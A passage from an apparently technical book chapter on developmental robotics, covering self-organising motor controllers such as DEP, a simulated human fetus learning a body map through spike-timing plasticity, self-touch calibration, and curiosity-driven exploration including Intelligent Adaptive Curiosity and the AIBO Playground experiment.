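In a robot with many joints, L is a matrix and the division becomes a matrix inversion. Der and Martius consider this implausible for real neurons, and they found that homeokinesis and related principles gave less specific patterns of behaviour. Differential extrinsic plasticity, or DEP, is their simpler replacement. It uses one layer of artificial neurons,

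yᵢ = tanh(Σⱼ Cᵢⱼxⱼ + hᵢ),

where xⱼ is the measured angle of joint j, yᵢ is the command to motor i and hᵢ is the neuron's threshold. Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from sensor j to motor i. The function tanh keeps each command between −1 and 1. While the robot moves, the connections change according to

τ dCᵢⱼ/dt = vᵢẋⱼ − Cᵢⱼ.

Here ẋⱼ is the speed at which joint j was moving, and vᵢ estimates how the command to motor i must have been changing to cause the movement observed a moment later. In the simplest case, each motor has one sensor and vᵢ is just the later speed of joint i. If the left hip swings forward and the right knee bends a moment later, the rule strengthens the connection from the hip's sensor to the knee's motor, so the next swing of the hip will drive the knee to bend. The last term makes old connections fade over a time τ. Der and Martius also continually rescale the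 connections to keep their overall strength near a chosen value κ. Movement dies out if κ is too small and becomes fully chaotic if it is too large.

DEP modifies a standard rule, differential Hebbian learning, which uses the motor command's rate of change where DEP uses vᵢ. The difference matters because vᵢ also includes the effects of outside forces on the joint, such as a shove from the ground. Der and Martius compared the two rules on a simulated six-legged robot. The standard rule couldn't start the robot from rest, so after ten seconds they gave it a copy of the connections that DEP had formed. Even then, it failed to keep the robot moving, and a strong push at 45 seconds hardly affected its connections. The robot with DEP changed its behaviour in response to the push. The comparison shows that DEP depends on the body's reactions to produce variety, although the standard rule can sometimes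 sustain movement from a different start.

All the connections begin at zero, and the process contains no randomness. In one experiment, the simulated humanoid dropped to the floor and ended up face down, and the impact moved its joints slightly. DEP amplified these movements into hip swaying, then into a long series of other patterns. About four and a half minutes into the recording, the robot was crawling steadily. It mostly crawled forwards because, according to Der and Martius, its lower legs make crawling backwards difficult. When the researchers weakened its arms, it crawled closer to the floor.

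The six-legged robot's front and back are almost alike, and in most runs it swayed or jumped on the spot. To get it walking, Der and Martius added delayed sensor signals and set by hand some of the relations from which the rule computes vᵢ. In one version, they made neighbouring legs on the same side tend towards opposite movements. The robot then produced several gaits, including the tripod gait of insects, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing. It switched to the tripod after its front legs got stuck. The researchers had prescribed some of the coordination that a gait requires, though not the individual gaits. Like the twelve-legged robot, this one did not travel reliably until someone added an asymmetry.

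In another experiment the humanoid sat on a stool with its hands attached to the cranks of a heavy wheel. Its arms moved irregularly at first and then began to turn the wheel steadily. This happened only if the wheel was heavy enough for its inertia to push back on the arms. The researchers chose the task when they attached the hands, since a crank allows little sustained movement except turning, although Der and Martius describe the robot as finding the task. Two robots attached to opposite cranks also came to turn the wheel together, with no information about each other except the forces on their arms. Der and Martius call this cooperation, but it resembles the way two pendulum clocks on a shared beam fall into step, and it gives no reason to think that either robot took account of the other.

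Der and Martius conclude that the earliest stage of sensorimotor development needs no separate curiosity, goal or reward. Their experiments do show that varied and coordinated movement can arise without them. DEP is still a form of learning, because experience changes the connections. The rule stayed the same across robots, but its settings differed, with κ = 1.4 and τ = 4 seconds for crawling and κ = 2.2 and τ = 0.4 seconds for the six-legged robot. The method of rescaling the connections also determined whether every motor took part or some could fall idle. Der and Martius acknowledge that sensory signals in larger animals arrive too late for the current rule, and suggest that predicted sensations could be used instead.

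### Goals and memory

A goal should affect how an agent responds when it is pushed off course. If a robot is trying to turn a wheel clockwise and someone reverses it, the robot should try to turn it back. When researchers reversed the DEP humanoid's wheel, the robot soon began turning it in the new direction. This makes the robot easy to guide by hand, but it also suggests that turning the wheel was never its goal.

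The coupled maps have no memory beyond the present state of the body and the controller. DEP's connections hold a trace of recent movement, which fades over the time τ. Der and Martius could save the connections during a gait and restore them later, and the robot usually repeated the gait with DEP switched off. Tsukahara and Kuniyoshi could impose a known movement on the chaotic system as a bias and then release it. In both cases the researchers, not the robot, chose which movement to keep or recall.

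Shim and Husbands (2012), in *Chaotic Exploration and Learning of Locomotion Behaviors*, automated both steps. They gave each joint a pair of oscillators, which at first affected the other joints only through the body. A single signal, the robot's forward speed E, controlled how chaotic all the oscillators were. The robot compared E with an expected speed E_d, a slow running average of its past speed, and the level of chaos moved towards

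μ = μ_c / (1 + e^(16E/E_d − 8)),

where μ_c is the maximum. At a quarter of the expected speed the target is about 98% of the maximum, at half the expected speed it is 50%, and at three quarters it is below 2%. Once the robot reaches the expected speed, the chaos switches off. Connections between the oscillators then gradually become active and store the movement. A further mechanism rescales each sensor's signal to suit its oscillator, which lets the same controller run different bodies.

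In more than 1,000 initial runs with the chaos off, a simulated swimmer with four finned arms settled into six kinds of movement. Swimming straight, rather like a frog, had an average speed score of 0.7 and swimming in circles scored 0.6, while the other four scored 0.06 or less. In 100 runs with the chaotic search on, the swimmer ended in one of the fast patterns more often than in 100 runs without it. But it also often settled on a slow "peg-leg" movement, because that pattern was very stable in this body. The sliding standard is partly responsible, because it drops when a robot stays slow for long enough, which weakens the search.

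Memory mattered more for a simulated four-legged walker. None of its gaits lasted permanently without stored connections, but with them and the sensor adjustment, it could keep a gait that resembled walking. In one successful run with the swimmer, the researchers cut a fin to a tenth of its length after the robot had learned to swim. The robot slowed down and the chaos returned, but within a few hundred strokes it had found and stored a new way of swimming, even though the controller was given no description of the damage.

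This robot does have something like a goal, since it gives up slow movements and keeps fast ones. Shim and Husbands set that goal when they chose to select for speed. The body still limited what the search could find. By their account, a heavier swimmer would pass on less of the force of each stroke, so its arms would influence one another less.

More recent work also separates producing movements from choosing among them. *DEP-RL* (2022) combines DEP with a policy trained by reward, for robots and simulated bodies driven by many muscles. DEP produces coordinated movements to explore, but it can get stuck repeating one pattern, and in simple systems a tiny disturbance can determine which one. The policy's actions break the repetition, which a human operator had to do in earlier experiments. The reward determines which of the body's movements the robot learns to use.

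## How a simulated fetus learns a map of its body

The twelve-legged robot keeps no record of what its body has felt, so it learns nothing from its movements. In *An Embodied Brain Model of the Human Foetus*, Yamada, Kanazawa and colleagues (2016) placed a simulated fetus in a simulated uterus and connected it to a model of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. They studied whether the model cortex could use the sensations from the fetus's own movements to learn to tell one part of the body from another.

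Human fetuses move spontaneously from about eight weeks, and signals from their skin and muscles begin to reach the cortex in the third trimester. Experiments on newborn animals suggest that such signals help organise the nervous system. Researchers can't test this directly in people, because they would have to alter what a human fetus feels. In a simulation, they can replace the uterus with a flat bed and leave everything else unchanged.

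### The body and the cortex

The simulated body has the size, weight and strength of a fetus at 32 weeks. It has 21 rigid parts, 36 degrees of freedom, 390 muscles and 3,000 touch receptors. The touch receptors are densest where people can best tell two nearby touches apart. Receptors in each muscle respond to stretch and tension, providing proprioception, the sense of the body's own position and movement. Kuniyoshi describes the simulated uterus as an elastic sphere of amniotic fluid, which supports the body and resists its movements.

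Each muscle has its own oscillator, a small spinal circuit that produces a rhythm and responds to the receptors in that muscle. The researchers deliberately left out wiring between the circuits of different muscles, so the circuits influence one another only through the body, as the robot's legs did. A burst of random input started the fetus moving, and the movement then sustained itself. It shared several features that doctors and researchers use to describe real fetal movement, such as a constantly changing combination of moving body parts.

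To build the cortex, Yamada and colleagues used brain scans of 15 infants. They divided the surface into 87,555 small blocks and put 30 neurons in each, about 2.6 million in total. Of every 30 neurons, 25 are excitatory, meaning they make other neurons more likely to fire, and five are inhibitory. Each neuron receives connections from 1,000 neurons of each type, so the whole cortex has about 5.3 billion connections.

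The neurons communicate by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. An excitatory spike raises the voltage of the neuron that receives it, and the voltage then falls back towards its resting level. If enough excitatory spikes arrive close together, the voltage reaches −50 millivolts and the neuron fires its own spike. The voltage then resets to −60 millivolts, and the neuron cannot fire again for two milliseconds.

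Without any sensory input, the cortex stayed active and showed several statistical features of real brain activity. One was a lognormal distribution of firing rates, in which most neurons fire rarely and a few fire often. Yamada and colleagues say that these features emerged, which is partly true, but they had also given the initial connection strengths a lognormal distribution, based on earlier data, so the lognormal firing rates are not very surprising.

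The researchers also supplied part of the body map. They sorted the touch and muscle signals into four groups (leg, trunk, arm and head) and connected these to neighbouring strips of cortex in the order found in the human brain. Within each strip, they connected the signals at random. The experiment can therefore show how neurons inside and outside the arm strip come to respond to the arm, but not how a brain comes to have a separate place for the arm.

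### Spike-timing-dependent plasticity

The cortex learns by changing the strength of the connections between its excitatory neurons. The rule it uses is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, which neuroscientists have observed in developing brains. Suppose that one neuron sends a spike to another, and let s be the time in milliseconds from the arrival of that spike until the receiving neuron fires. If the receiving neuron fired before the spike arrived, s is negative. In the standard form of the rule, with the constants that Yamada and colleagues chose, the strength w of the connection changes by

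Δw = 0.001 e^(−s/20) if s > 0,

Δw = −0.0012 e^(s/20) if s < 0.

A connection gains about 0.0006 in strength when a spike arrives 10 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, because the spike may have helped to make it fire. It loses about 0.0007 when the spike arrives 10 milliseconds after the neuron fires, too late to have helped. Since the maximum strength is 0.21, a connection would need roughly 350 well-timed spikes to grow from zero to its limit. If two neurons fire at unrelated times, early and late arrivals are about equally common, and the connection slowly weakens because the losses are slightly larger than the gains.

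A neuron might receive weak signals from two places on the arm and one on the leg. One weak signal rarely makes it fire. When something presses on the whole arm, both arm signals arrive together, the neuron fires a moment later, and both connections grow stronger. The leg's signals arrive at unrelated times, so their connection weakens. The neuron comes to respond to the arm, although the rule doesn't refer to arms or legs. What it learns depends on which signals tend to occur together, and the body and its surroundings determine that.

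### Learning in the uterus and on a flat bed

Yamada and colleagues compared two environments, with the same body, nervous system and learning settings in each. In one, the fetus floated in the uterus. In the other, it lay on a flat, rigid bed, with gravity but without fluid or a membrane. After 1,000 seconds, they froze the connections and fed in signals from different parts of the body. They counted a block of neurons as responding if its firing rate was more than three standard deviations above its resting rate.

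| Measure | Uterus | Flat bed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between touch signals from the same body part | much higher | lower |
| Correlation between touch signals from different body parts | slightly higher | lower |
| Correlation between muscle signals from the same body part | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Correlation between muscle signals from different body parts | lower | higher |
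| Number of blocks that responded to a single body part | higher | lower |
| Share of blocks responding to muscle signals that needed several body parts at once | 21.1% | 32.0% |

The fluid explains much of this. When an arm moves slowly through it, the fluid presses on much of the arm's skin at once, so touch signals from the arm rise and fall together, while the other limbs can move independently. Air does not put this continuous pressure on a moving arm. And when a leg pushes against the bed, the pressure on the back also changes, which links signals from distant parts of the body.

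A simple calculation shows how a shared pressure affects the signals. Let two receptors on the arm read c + n₁ and c + n₂, where c is the pressure that reaches both and n₁ and n₂ are independent local fluctuations of equal variance. The correlation between the readings is

var(c) / (var(c) + var(n)).

If the variance of the shared pressure is four times that of the local fluctuations, the correlation is 0.8. If it is only a quarter, the correlation is 0.2, which is a much weaker signal for STDP to learn from.

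Kuniyoshi later summarised the result as well segregated cortical responses in the fetus in the uterus and much weaker, "unsegregated" responses in the fetus on the bed. This slightly overstates the difference. The uterus improved the map, but Yamada and colleagues found blocks specific to one body part in both conditions.

Yamada and colleagues ran five simulations in each condition and report a probability below 0.001 for the difference in single-part responses. The rank-sum test they used can't produce a value that small from five runs against five. Even if every run in the uterus scored higher than every run on the bed, the two-sided probability would be 2/252, or about 0.008. They must have counted something more numerous than whole runs, such as separate patterns of stimulation. They do say the results were consistent across runs.

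A bigger problem is that each cortex was tested with signals from its own environment, although both received the same number. The cortex that had learned in the uterus therefore received more closely correlated touch signals during the test as well as during learning. Correlated signals make neurons fire more readily in any network, trained or not. Testing each cortex on the other's signals would show how much of the difference came from learning.

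The next experiment partly avoids this problem. The researchers moved each cortex into an identical newborn body, set to 40 weeks, and laid both bodies on a flat bed. Each body then moved its right arm while a low-resolution camera in its head supplied visual signals. The researchers counted the blocks that responded when vision and bodily sensation arrived together but not when either arrived alone. The cortex that had learned in the uterus had more of these blocks.

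Yamada and colleagues conclude that a good body map prepares the brain to combine the senses after birth. That is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation. A block that responds fairly strongly to the arm may fall just short of the threshold, and any extra input, visual or not, will then push it over. If learning in the uterus strengthened responses to the arm in general, the count would rise even if the cortex had learned nothing about how sight and touch correspond. The cortex had no visual input during its 1,000 seconds of learning. A stricter test would check whether the cortex responds differently when the camera shows the arm in the wrong place.

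### When touch changes movement

The cortex in these experiments received signals from the body but sent none back, because the nerve fibres that carry commands from the cortex to the spinal cord are immature at this age. The map therefore had no effect on the fetus's movements. In an earlier, simpler model, touch did affect movement. Mori and Kuniyoshi (2010), in *A human fetus development simulation*, connected the touch receptors directly to the motor neurons and oscillators of the spinal circuit. The body in that model had 198 muscles, according to a later paper, *Chaotic itinerancy within the coupled dynamics*.

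The connections followed a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. The researchers looked for two changes that doctors see in human fetuses: jerky limb movements become more common, and later the hands touch the face more often. Both changes appeared in the simulation in the same order as in fetuses, and that order held when the researchers varied the strength of the connections from touch to muscles over a threefold range.

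Kuniyoshi explains the jerky movements as positive feedback. When an arm moves, the touch receptors on its hand and the muscles that move it are active together, so the connections between them strengthen. The next movement then makes the same muscles push harder. The fetus naturally holds its hands near its face, and as the arm movements become more abrupt, the hands hit the face more often. Each hit activates many receptors on the hand and face at once, which strengthens their connections to whichever muscles brought the hand and face together.

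To test this explanation, the researchers spread the receptors evenly over the skin instead of concentrating them on the face, hands and feet. Jerky movements and hand-to-face contacts then increased significantly less. This ablation is useful because it changes only where the body can feel, not the learning rule. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's project page *infant simulator* concludes that a human-like distribution of touch leads to human-like development. That distribution clearly helped in the simulation, but so did the posture, which the researchers had also copied from human anatomy.

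Nobody rewarded the fetus for touching its face, and no part of the program specified that movement. Face-touching is a better example of emergence than the body map, whose layout the researchers had partly fixed in advance. The same project page describes a 2006 model in which a body map organised itself in a simulated cortex and the fetus's behaviour became simpler with experience in the uterus.

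Real fetuses seem to do something more advanced. *Learning Body Models* (Hoffmann, 2021) reports that from 19 weeks, fetuses open their mouths before the hand arrives, and that from 22 weeks, the hand's path and speed depend on whether it is going to the mouth or the eyes. A reflex triggered by a touch on the face can't explain why the mouth opens before the touch. The fetus must either somehow predict the hand's arrival or have a link between arm and mouth that exists before learning.

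### What self-touch adds

When a fetus touches its own knee, the skin of its hand and knee responds at the same moment, which researchers call double touch. Touching the wall of the uterus produces a signal only from the hand, so double touch could help a fetus distinguish its own body from everything else. Kuniyoshi proposes that a further layer of neurons, fed by the first body map, could learn these paired signals and link them to the commands that produced them. The result would be a body schema, a representation of the body that guides movement.

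Kuniyoshi expects this to be easier before birth than after. An arm moving through fluid feels weak, continuous pressure, then a blunt peak when it hits something. In air, the skin registers no touch until contact. The STDP rule could then barely connect the start of the movement with its end, because a spike that arrives 100 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires has less than 1% of the effect of one that arrives immediately before. This is a hypothesis, and his fetus models have tested only its first stage.

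Human fetuses touch their own bodies often. According to Hoffmann, they first touch the most sensitive areas, mainly the face and the soles of the feet. From 26 to 28 weeks they also touch their thighs, legs and knees, and use the backs of their hands. He considers self-touch a key way for infants to learn about the body as an object in space, but he calls this an assumption of his work.

Geometry gives a good reason to take the idea seriously. Suppose a robot touches its right forearm with its left hand. It can work out the position of the point of contact in two ways, by following the joints of the left arm from the trunk or by following those of the right. Write p_L and p_R for these positions, q for the measured joint angles and φ for everything about the body that the robot doesn't know exactly, such as the lengths of its limbs and the places of its touch sensors. A correct body model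 must satisfy

p_L(q, φ) = p_R(q, φ)

at every touch. If the two positions are 2 centimetres apart, then something in φ is wrong. One touch can't show what, but the robot can collect touches in many postures and choose the φ that makes the squared gaps as small as possible overall. Hoffmann's group has developed calibration methods based on self-contact, which need no measuring equipment outside the robot.

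A robot cannot learn its overall size from self-touch alone, though. If it estimates every length in its body at twice the true value, both calculated positions move outwards by the same factor and still agree. It needs at least one known length or another source of information, such as an object of known size. The method also assumes that an engineer has told the robot which joints it has and how they are connected, a description that an infant doesn't have.

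### Robots with artificial skin

Before a robot can use double touch, it has to know which of its sensors are neighbours. Hoffmann and colleagues studied this with the iCub's artificial skin. They used a self-organising map, a sheet of artificial neurons in which each neuron i stores a template wᵢ of a touch pattern. When a touch x arrives, the neuron with the closest template wins, and the templates change by

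Δwᵢ = η hᵢ (x − wᵢ).

The learning rate η sets the size of the change. The factor hᵢ is largest for the winner and falls with distance from it on the sheet, so neighbouring neurons move towards similar touches. After many touches, neurons close together on the sheet usually respond to places close together on the skin.

The resulting map looks like the "homunculus", the distorted figure of the body that neuroscientists draw along the surface of the cortex. But *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (2019) gives two reasons for caution. First, the researchers restricted the area of skin each group of neurons could respond to, which fixed the map's overall layout in advance. This imitated a layout that genes help determine. Second, the touches came from a simulation or from experimenters, not from the robot itself. To imitate double touch, two experimenters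 pressed the skin in different places.

*Generation of tactile maps for artificial skin* found that the structure of a robot's tactile data alone is enough to recover even skin surfaces with complicated shapes. Joints are harder to map, partly because neuroscientists don't know exactly what information about the joints the corresponding brain area encodes, so it isn't clear what a successful map should look like. *The homunculus for proprioception* (2019) applied the restricted map to a humanoid's joint angles and describes its results as "highly preliminary".

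In *Active exploration for body model learning through self-touch on a humanoid robot* (2020), a simulated humanoid with artificial skin explored its own body and learned to reach its touch sensors. In *Baby Sophia* (2025), Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues trained a simulated infant to touch itself by rewarding it for discovering new contacts and touching more of its body. They call this curiosity without external supervision, although they designed the reward to encourage self-touch. In Mori and Kuniyoshi's simulated fetus, hand-to-face contact increased without any reward.

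Once a robot has a map of its skin, it can extend the map to the space around its body. In *Peripersonal Space and Margin of Safety around the Body*, Roncone, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016) had an iCub learn to associate what it saw near a patch of skin with touches on that patch. Each patch came to respond to objects approaching within a region of space in front of it. A simple controller could then use these responses to move any chosen part of the body away from the object or towards it, a practical use that the simulated fetus's body map lacked.

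### From the simulated fetus to real ones

Yamada and colleagues suggest that their flat-bed simulation may help explain why infants born early are at greater risk of problems with touch and with combining the senses. Clinical studies report such problems, but preterm infants differ from full-term infants in many ways that the simulation omits, including illness, medical treatment and the causes of the early birth. Kuniyoshi himself calls the bed an "extreme version" of preterm birth. People pick up and handle a real preterm infant, and it doesn't spend its first weeks lying unsupported on a hard surface.

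Hospital staff often swaddle preterm infants or surround them with soft supports to recreate some of the containment of the uterus. Mori and Kuniyoshi (2010), in *A Developmental Nervous System Model for Fetal Reflexive Behaviors*, give this practice, known as nesting, as a reason for studying what fetuses learn. The later model by Yamada and colleagues would be well suited to testing it. They removed the fluid, the membrane and the buoyancy together, so their comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Researchers could add a soft border to the bed, or remove the fluid and keep the membrane, and see which change restores the body map. Yamada and colleagues describe the benefits of this kind of care for real infants as controversial.

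The cortical wiring of the simulated normal fetus came from scans of 15 infants who were born preterm. They were born at 29 weeks on average and scanned at about 39, so their brains had developed outside the uterus for about ten weeks. They showed no brain lesions and developed normally until at least 18 months, and both conditions used the same wiring, so this doesn't bias the comparison. But the "uterine" fetus combined a 32-week body with the brain connections of older infants who had left the uterus early.

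The simulated cortex is also much simpler than a real one. It lacks the six layers, and the model omits the structures beneath it, such as the thalamus, that normally relay signals from the skin. Only the connections between excitatory neurons can change. The cortex doesn't grow, and learning lasts less than 17 minutes, while a fetus at 32 weeks usually has about two months left in the uterus. The researchers also reduced the size of the learning steps by 10% every 100 seconds, so by the end they were about 39% of their original size. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the uterus leads to a permanently better map or only to a faster start. If the cortex trained on the bed would catch up within a few hours, the result would have little bearing on the later lives of preterm children.

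Data from real fetuses could settle some of these questions, but they are scarce. Researchers can watch a fetus move and touch itself, but they can't track how the connections in its cortex change. *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior*, a review of observations and experiments, argues that a fetus's first movements allow it to feel its own body and the consequences of moving. This claim is consistent with the simulation, but the review does not test the proposed mechanism. Kanazawa and colleagues recorded wriggling babies only after birth, when amniotic fluid no longer surrounded them.

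Newer models have improved parts of the simulation. In September 2022, Dongmin Kim, Hoshinori Kanazawa and Yasuo Kuniyoshi presented a simulated fetus in a soft uterus at a conference. It is the latest fetus simulation on the publication list of Kuniyoshi's laboratory at the University of Tokyo. The list then includes two studies from 2023 on how reaching and coordinated muscle use develop in simulated infants. In October 2026, Vaculinova and Hoffmann still named the soft-uterus model as their example of a fetus simulator.

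Models of other animals include some of the missing brain structures. *Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model* (Kuniyoshi, Kuriyama and colleagues, 2023) connected a simulated mouse body to a brain model with a thalamus, cerebellum and basal ganglia as well as a cortex. (The first author is Yusuke Kuniyoshi, not the Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the fetus models.) The simulation ran on several computers at once, including the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

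## Curiosity as a reward for learning

The simulated fetus learned which sensations tend to occur together, but it could not use this knowledge to touch its knee on purpose. To do that, an agent has to know what its motor commands do. One way to find out is motor babbling, in which the agent issues random commands, records what it senses after each one, and uses the record to learn two models. A forward model predicts the result of a command, such as where the hand will end up if the elbow bends by 30 degrees. An inverse model supplies a command that should produce a desired result.

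Engineers can derive both models for a rigid arm from its geometry. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) points out that this often fails for soft bodies, which are hard to model, and for the objects in people's homes, which nobody can list in advance. In these cases, a robot has to learn from its own trials. Each trial takes time, so the robot can try only a tiny fraction of the possible movements.

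The inverse model is usually harder to learn, because several commands can have the same result. For example, an arm with two 30-centimetre segments can reach a target 42 centimetres straight ahead of the shoulder with its elbow out to the left (shoulder at +45 degrees, elbow at −90) or to the right (−45 and +90). A learner that averages these two solutions will set both joints to zero, and the straight arm will overshoot the target by 18 centimetres.

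As the simulated humanoid showed, random commands are also an inefficient way to collect examples. Many developmental roboticists therefore reward the robot for exploring. The reward is intrinsic, meaning that the robot computes it from its own learning or experience rather than from success at an assigned task. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, trace the idea to psychology. White argued in 1959 that needs such as food and safety can't explain why animals explore. Berlyne later proposed that the most rewarding situations are neither familiar nor completely new. Neither theory includes a formula a robot could use to calculate novelty, and roboticists have tried several that lead to very different behaviour.

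### Surprise, novelty and learning progress

Suppose a robot can choose to watch a light that flickers at random, turn its head towards a lamp it knows well, or bat at a hanging toy. For each activity, it predicts what it will sense and compares its average error over earlier attempts with its average error over recent ones.

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Reward for surprise | Reward for learning progress |
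|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the random light | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Turning towards the lamp | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Batting at the toy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If the robot's reward is surprise, measured as its prediction error, it will keep watching the light because practice never makes a random light predictable. Rewarding learning progress, the rate at which this error falls, leads the robot to the toy instead. Once the robot can predict the toy as well as it ever will, its progress there drops to zero and it moves on to something else.

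Surprise works well in some settings. Oudeyer and colleagues accept that seeking out the largest errors is efficient if everything in the world is learnable and equally noisy. Real surroundings are not like that. Their example is a robot that discovers it can run at speed into a wall. The bounce follows the laws of mechanics, but the robot would need perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it, so it may go on crashing. (The harm that free exploration can do is a subject for a later section.)

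Novelty measures how unfamiliar a situation is, whether or not the robot can predict it. Rolling a die soon stops being novel, though the outcome remains unpredictable. A new ball is novel even if it rolls predictably, like every other ball. A simple novelty reward is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has encountered the situation before. It falls from 0.5 after four encounters to 0.1 after a hundred.

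The robot's behaviour then depends on what counts as the same situation. If it counts activities, it will divide its time about equally between the light, the lamp and the toy. If it counts exact images, a screen of random flicker will stay novel for ever, because even a crude camera with 100 black-or-white pixels has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible images. Such choices also affected whether the agents in the virtual chick chambers came to prefer the familiar object.

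A robot can only estimate its learning progress, so chance can mislead it. Suppose it predicts whether the random light will be on or off, with an error of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the robot averages 25 errors at a time and compares averages taken 15 attempts apart, chance alone will typically change the average by about 0.1, which is as much as the real progress with the toy. The robot will therefore sometimes go back to the light by mistake, but it won't stay for long, because chance is as likely to raise the average error as to lower it.

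### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

A robot with several activities can also mistake switching between them for progress. If it switches from the light to the lamp, its error drops from 0.50 to 0.02. A robot that keeps only one record of its errors would count this as progress of 0.48, nearly five times what it can gain by practising with the toy, although it has learned nothing. It could earn the reward repeatedly by alternating between the light and the lamp. Earlier systems that rewarded progress had this weakness, but their designers had tested them only on robots with a single kind of activity.

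Oudeyer and colleagues proposed Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC) as the solution. The robot compares its errors only within the same kind of situation, and it has to work out the kinds itself. The procedure has five steps.

1. The robot stores each experience, consisting of what it sensed, the action it took and what it sensed next. At first all the experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region holds too many experiences (about 250), the robot splits it in two. It tries dividing the experiences by the value of one sensor or one motor setting, and picks the division that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
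3. Each region has its own forward model, called an expert, which learns only from the experiences in that region. In the experiments, the expert simply found the most similar stored experience and predicted the same outcome.
4. After every action, the robot adds the squared prediction error to the region's list. The learning progress in the region is

   P = ē(t − 15) − ē(t),

   where ē(t) is the average of roughly the last 25 errors in the list. The list grows only when the robot acts in that region, so time spent on other activities doesn't affect P.
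5. To choose its next action, the robot draws up a set of candidates, finds the region each one falls into and takes the action with the highest P. Now and then it acts at random instead, so that it continues to sample regions that seem unpromising.

The robot looks only one step ahead, which keeps the results easy to interpret. It would not choose an uninteresting activity in order to reach an interesting one later, though Oudeyer and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning could add this kind of planning.

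The first test of IAC used a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker, in a room with a toy that responded to sound. At some pitches the toy moved at random. At others it jumped to the robot, so the distance between them was always close to zero and easy to predict. At the remaining pitches it stood still, and the distance depended on how the robot drove its wheels, a relationship the robot could learn only with practice. The robot had no information about any of this. After about 250 actions it made its first split by pitch, at 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to a real boundary at 0.34. It then concentrated on the easy sounds, later switched to the harder learnable ones, and largely avoided the random ones.

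Over 100 simulations, the curious robot learned the harder task about 2.6 times as fast as one that acted at random, though its final error was only slightly lower (about 0.09 compared with 0.096). The random robot was ahead early on, because a third of its actions fell among the useful sounds while the curious robot was still practising the easy ones. After the curious robot switched to the useful sounds, it spent 85% of its time on them, which accounts for much of its advantage. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, also found a gain mainly in speed. Without curiosity, their simulated robots needed about twice as much training to carry out unfamiliar commands with similar success.

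### The Playground experiment

The better-known test of IAC used a physical robot, a Sony AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat. The mat held one toy that the robot could bite and another that it could bash with its leg. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash, or crouch and bite. It controlled these movements with five numbers: two for the direction of the head, two for the angle and strength of the bash, and one for the depth of the crouch. Its three yes-or-no sensors registered whether it saw a toy (the researchers had stuck easily recognised tags on the toys), whether it had something in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it.

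The robot started without knowing how any of these were connected. For example, it did not know that biting produces a result only when it faces the right toy. Bashing is harder because the swing sensor is in the head, so the robot has to hit the toy and look at it at the same time. After each action, it waited about a second for the toys to settle. A run took most of a day.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot started by doing everything equally often, and hardly ever bit or hit anything. It then went through a series of phases in which it concentrated on one kind of action:

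- It turned its head without biting or bashing.
- It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
- It bashed in all directions.
- It moved its gaze around one of the toys, which came in and out of view.
- It bit the toy that it could bite, often successfully.
- It bashed the other toy, also often successfully.

Nobody had rewarded the robot for biting or hitting a toy, or told it to try easier actions first. The phases and their order count as emergent under the three-part test described earlier.

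The order varied between runs. To find out how much, the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, used them to build a simulation of the play mat and ran IAC in it 200 times. Only 34% of the runs followed the full sequence of looking first, then biting and bashing aimlessly before doing each at the right toy. In most runs, though, the aimless version of each action came before the successful one, and biting came before bashing. Every run reached a period of regular successful biting, and 78% reached one of successful bashing. In one run, the robot concentrated on bashing the right toy before anything else. Oudeyer and colleagues compare this mixture of regularity and exceptions to infant development, in which some babies crawl before they can sit.

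These 200 runs had the same body, toys and recorded physics, so the differences between them must come from the robot's random choices, which led to different early experiences. Real robots would probably vary even more, since their motors wear and people walk past the mat.

The evidence that curiosity caused the phases is less complete. In the loudspeaker simulation, the researchers compared IAC with random action and with a robot that sought the largest errors. For the play mat, they rightly argue that a robot acting at random would show no phases, but they did not report how often other kinds of curiosity would produce a similar order. A robot rewarded for novelty might also look around first, then bite, then bash. Running the same 200 simulations with that reward would have been a useful comparison.

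### Why robots set their own goals

IAC needs many experiences in each region before it can estimate progress there, and the number of regions grows quickly with the number of motors. Baranes and Oudeyer put the limit for an improved version at about nine or ten control dimensions. The robot may also be curious about the wrong thing. For example, it can spend its time learning ten ways to push a ball forwards when learning to push it in ten directions would be more useful.

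Goal exploration reverses the procedure, so the robot first chooses an outcome, such as a place for its hand, and then looks for a command that achieves it. This helps because outcomes usually have far fewer dimensions than commands. Two numbers describe the position of a hand on a table, however many joints the arm has. If we divide each dimension into ten steps, there are 100 places for the hand, but 10^15 postures of an arm with 15 joints. The robot needs to know only one good posture for each place.

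Random commands are particularly bad at finding those postures. Suppose the arm's 15 segments are equally long, and each joint takes a random angle anywhere in a full circle. The segments then point in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, so the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the hand from the shoulder is only

1/√15 ≈ 0.26

of the arm's full length. A circle with this radius covers less than 7% of the area the hand could reach, yet about 63% of the random postures put the hand inside it. With 30 joints the circle shrinks to about 3% of the area. Real joints can't turn full circle, which changes the numbers, but adding joints still tends to concentrate random movements in a small part of what the body can do. A robot that picks places at random and tries to reach them will spread its attempts much more evenly.

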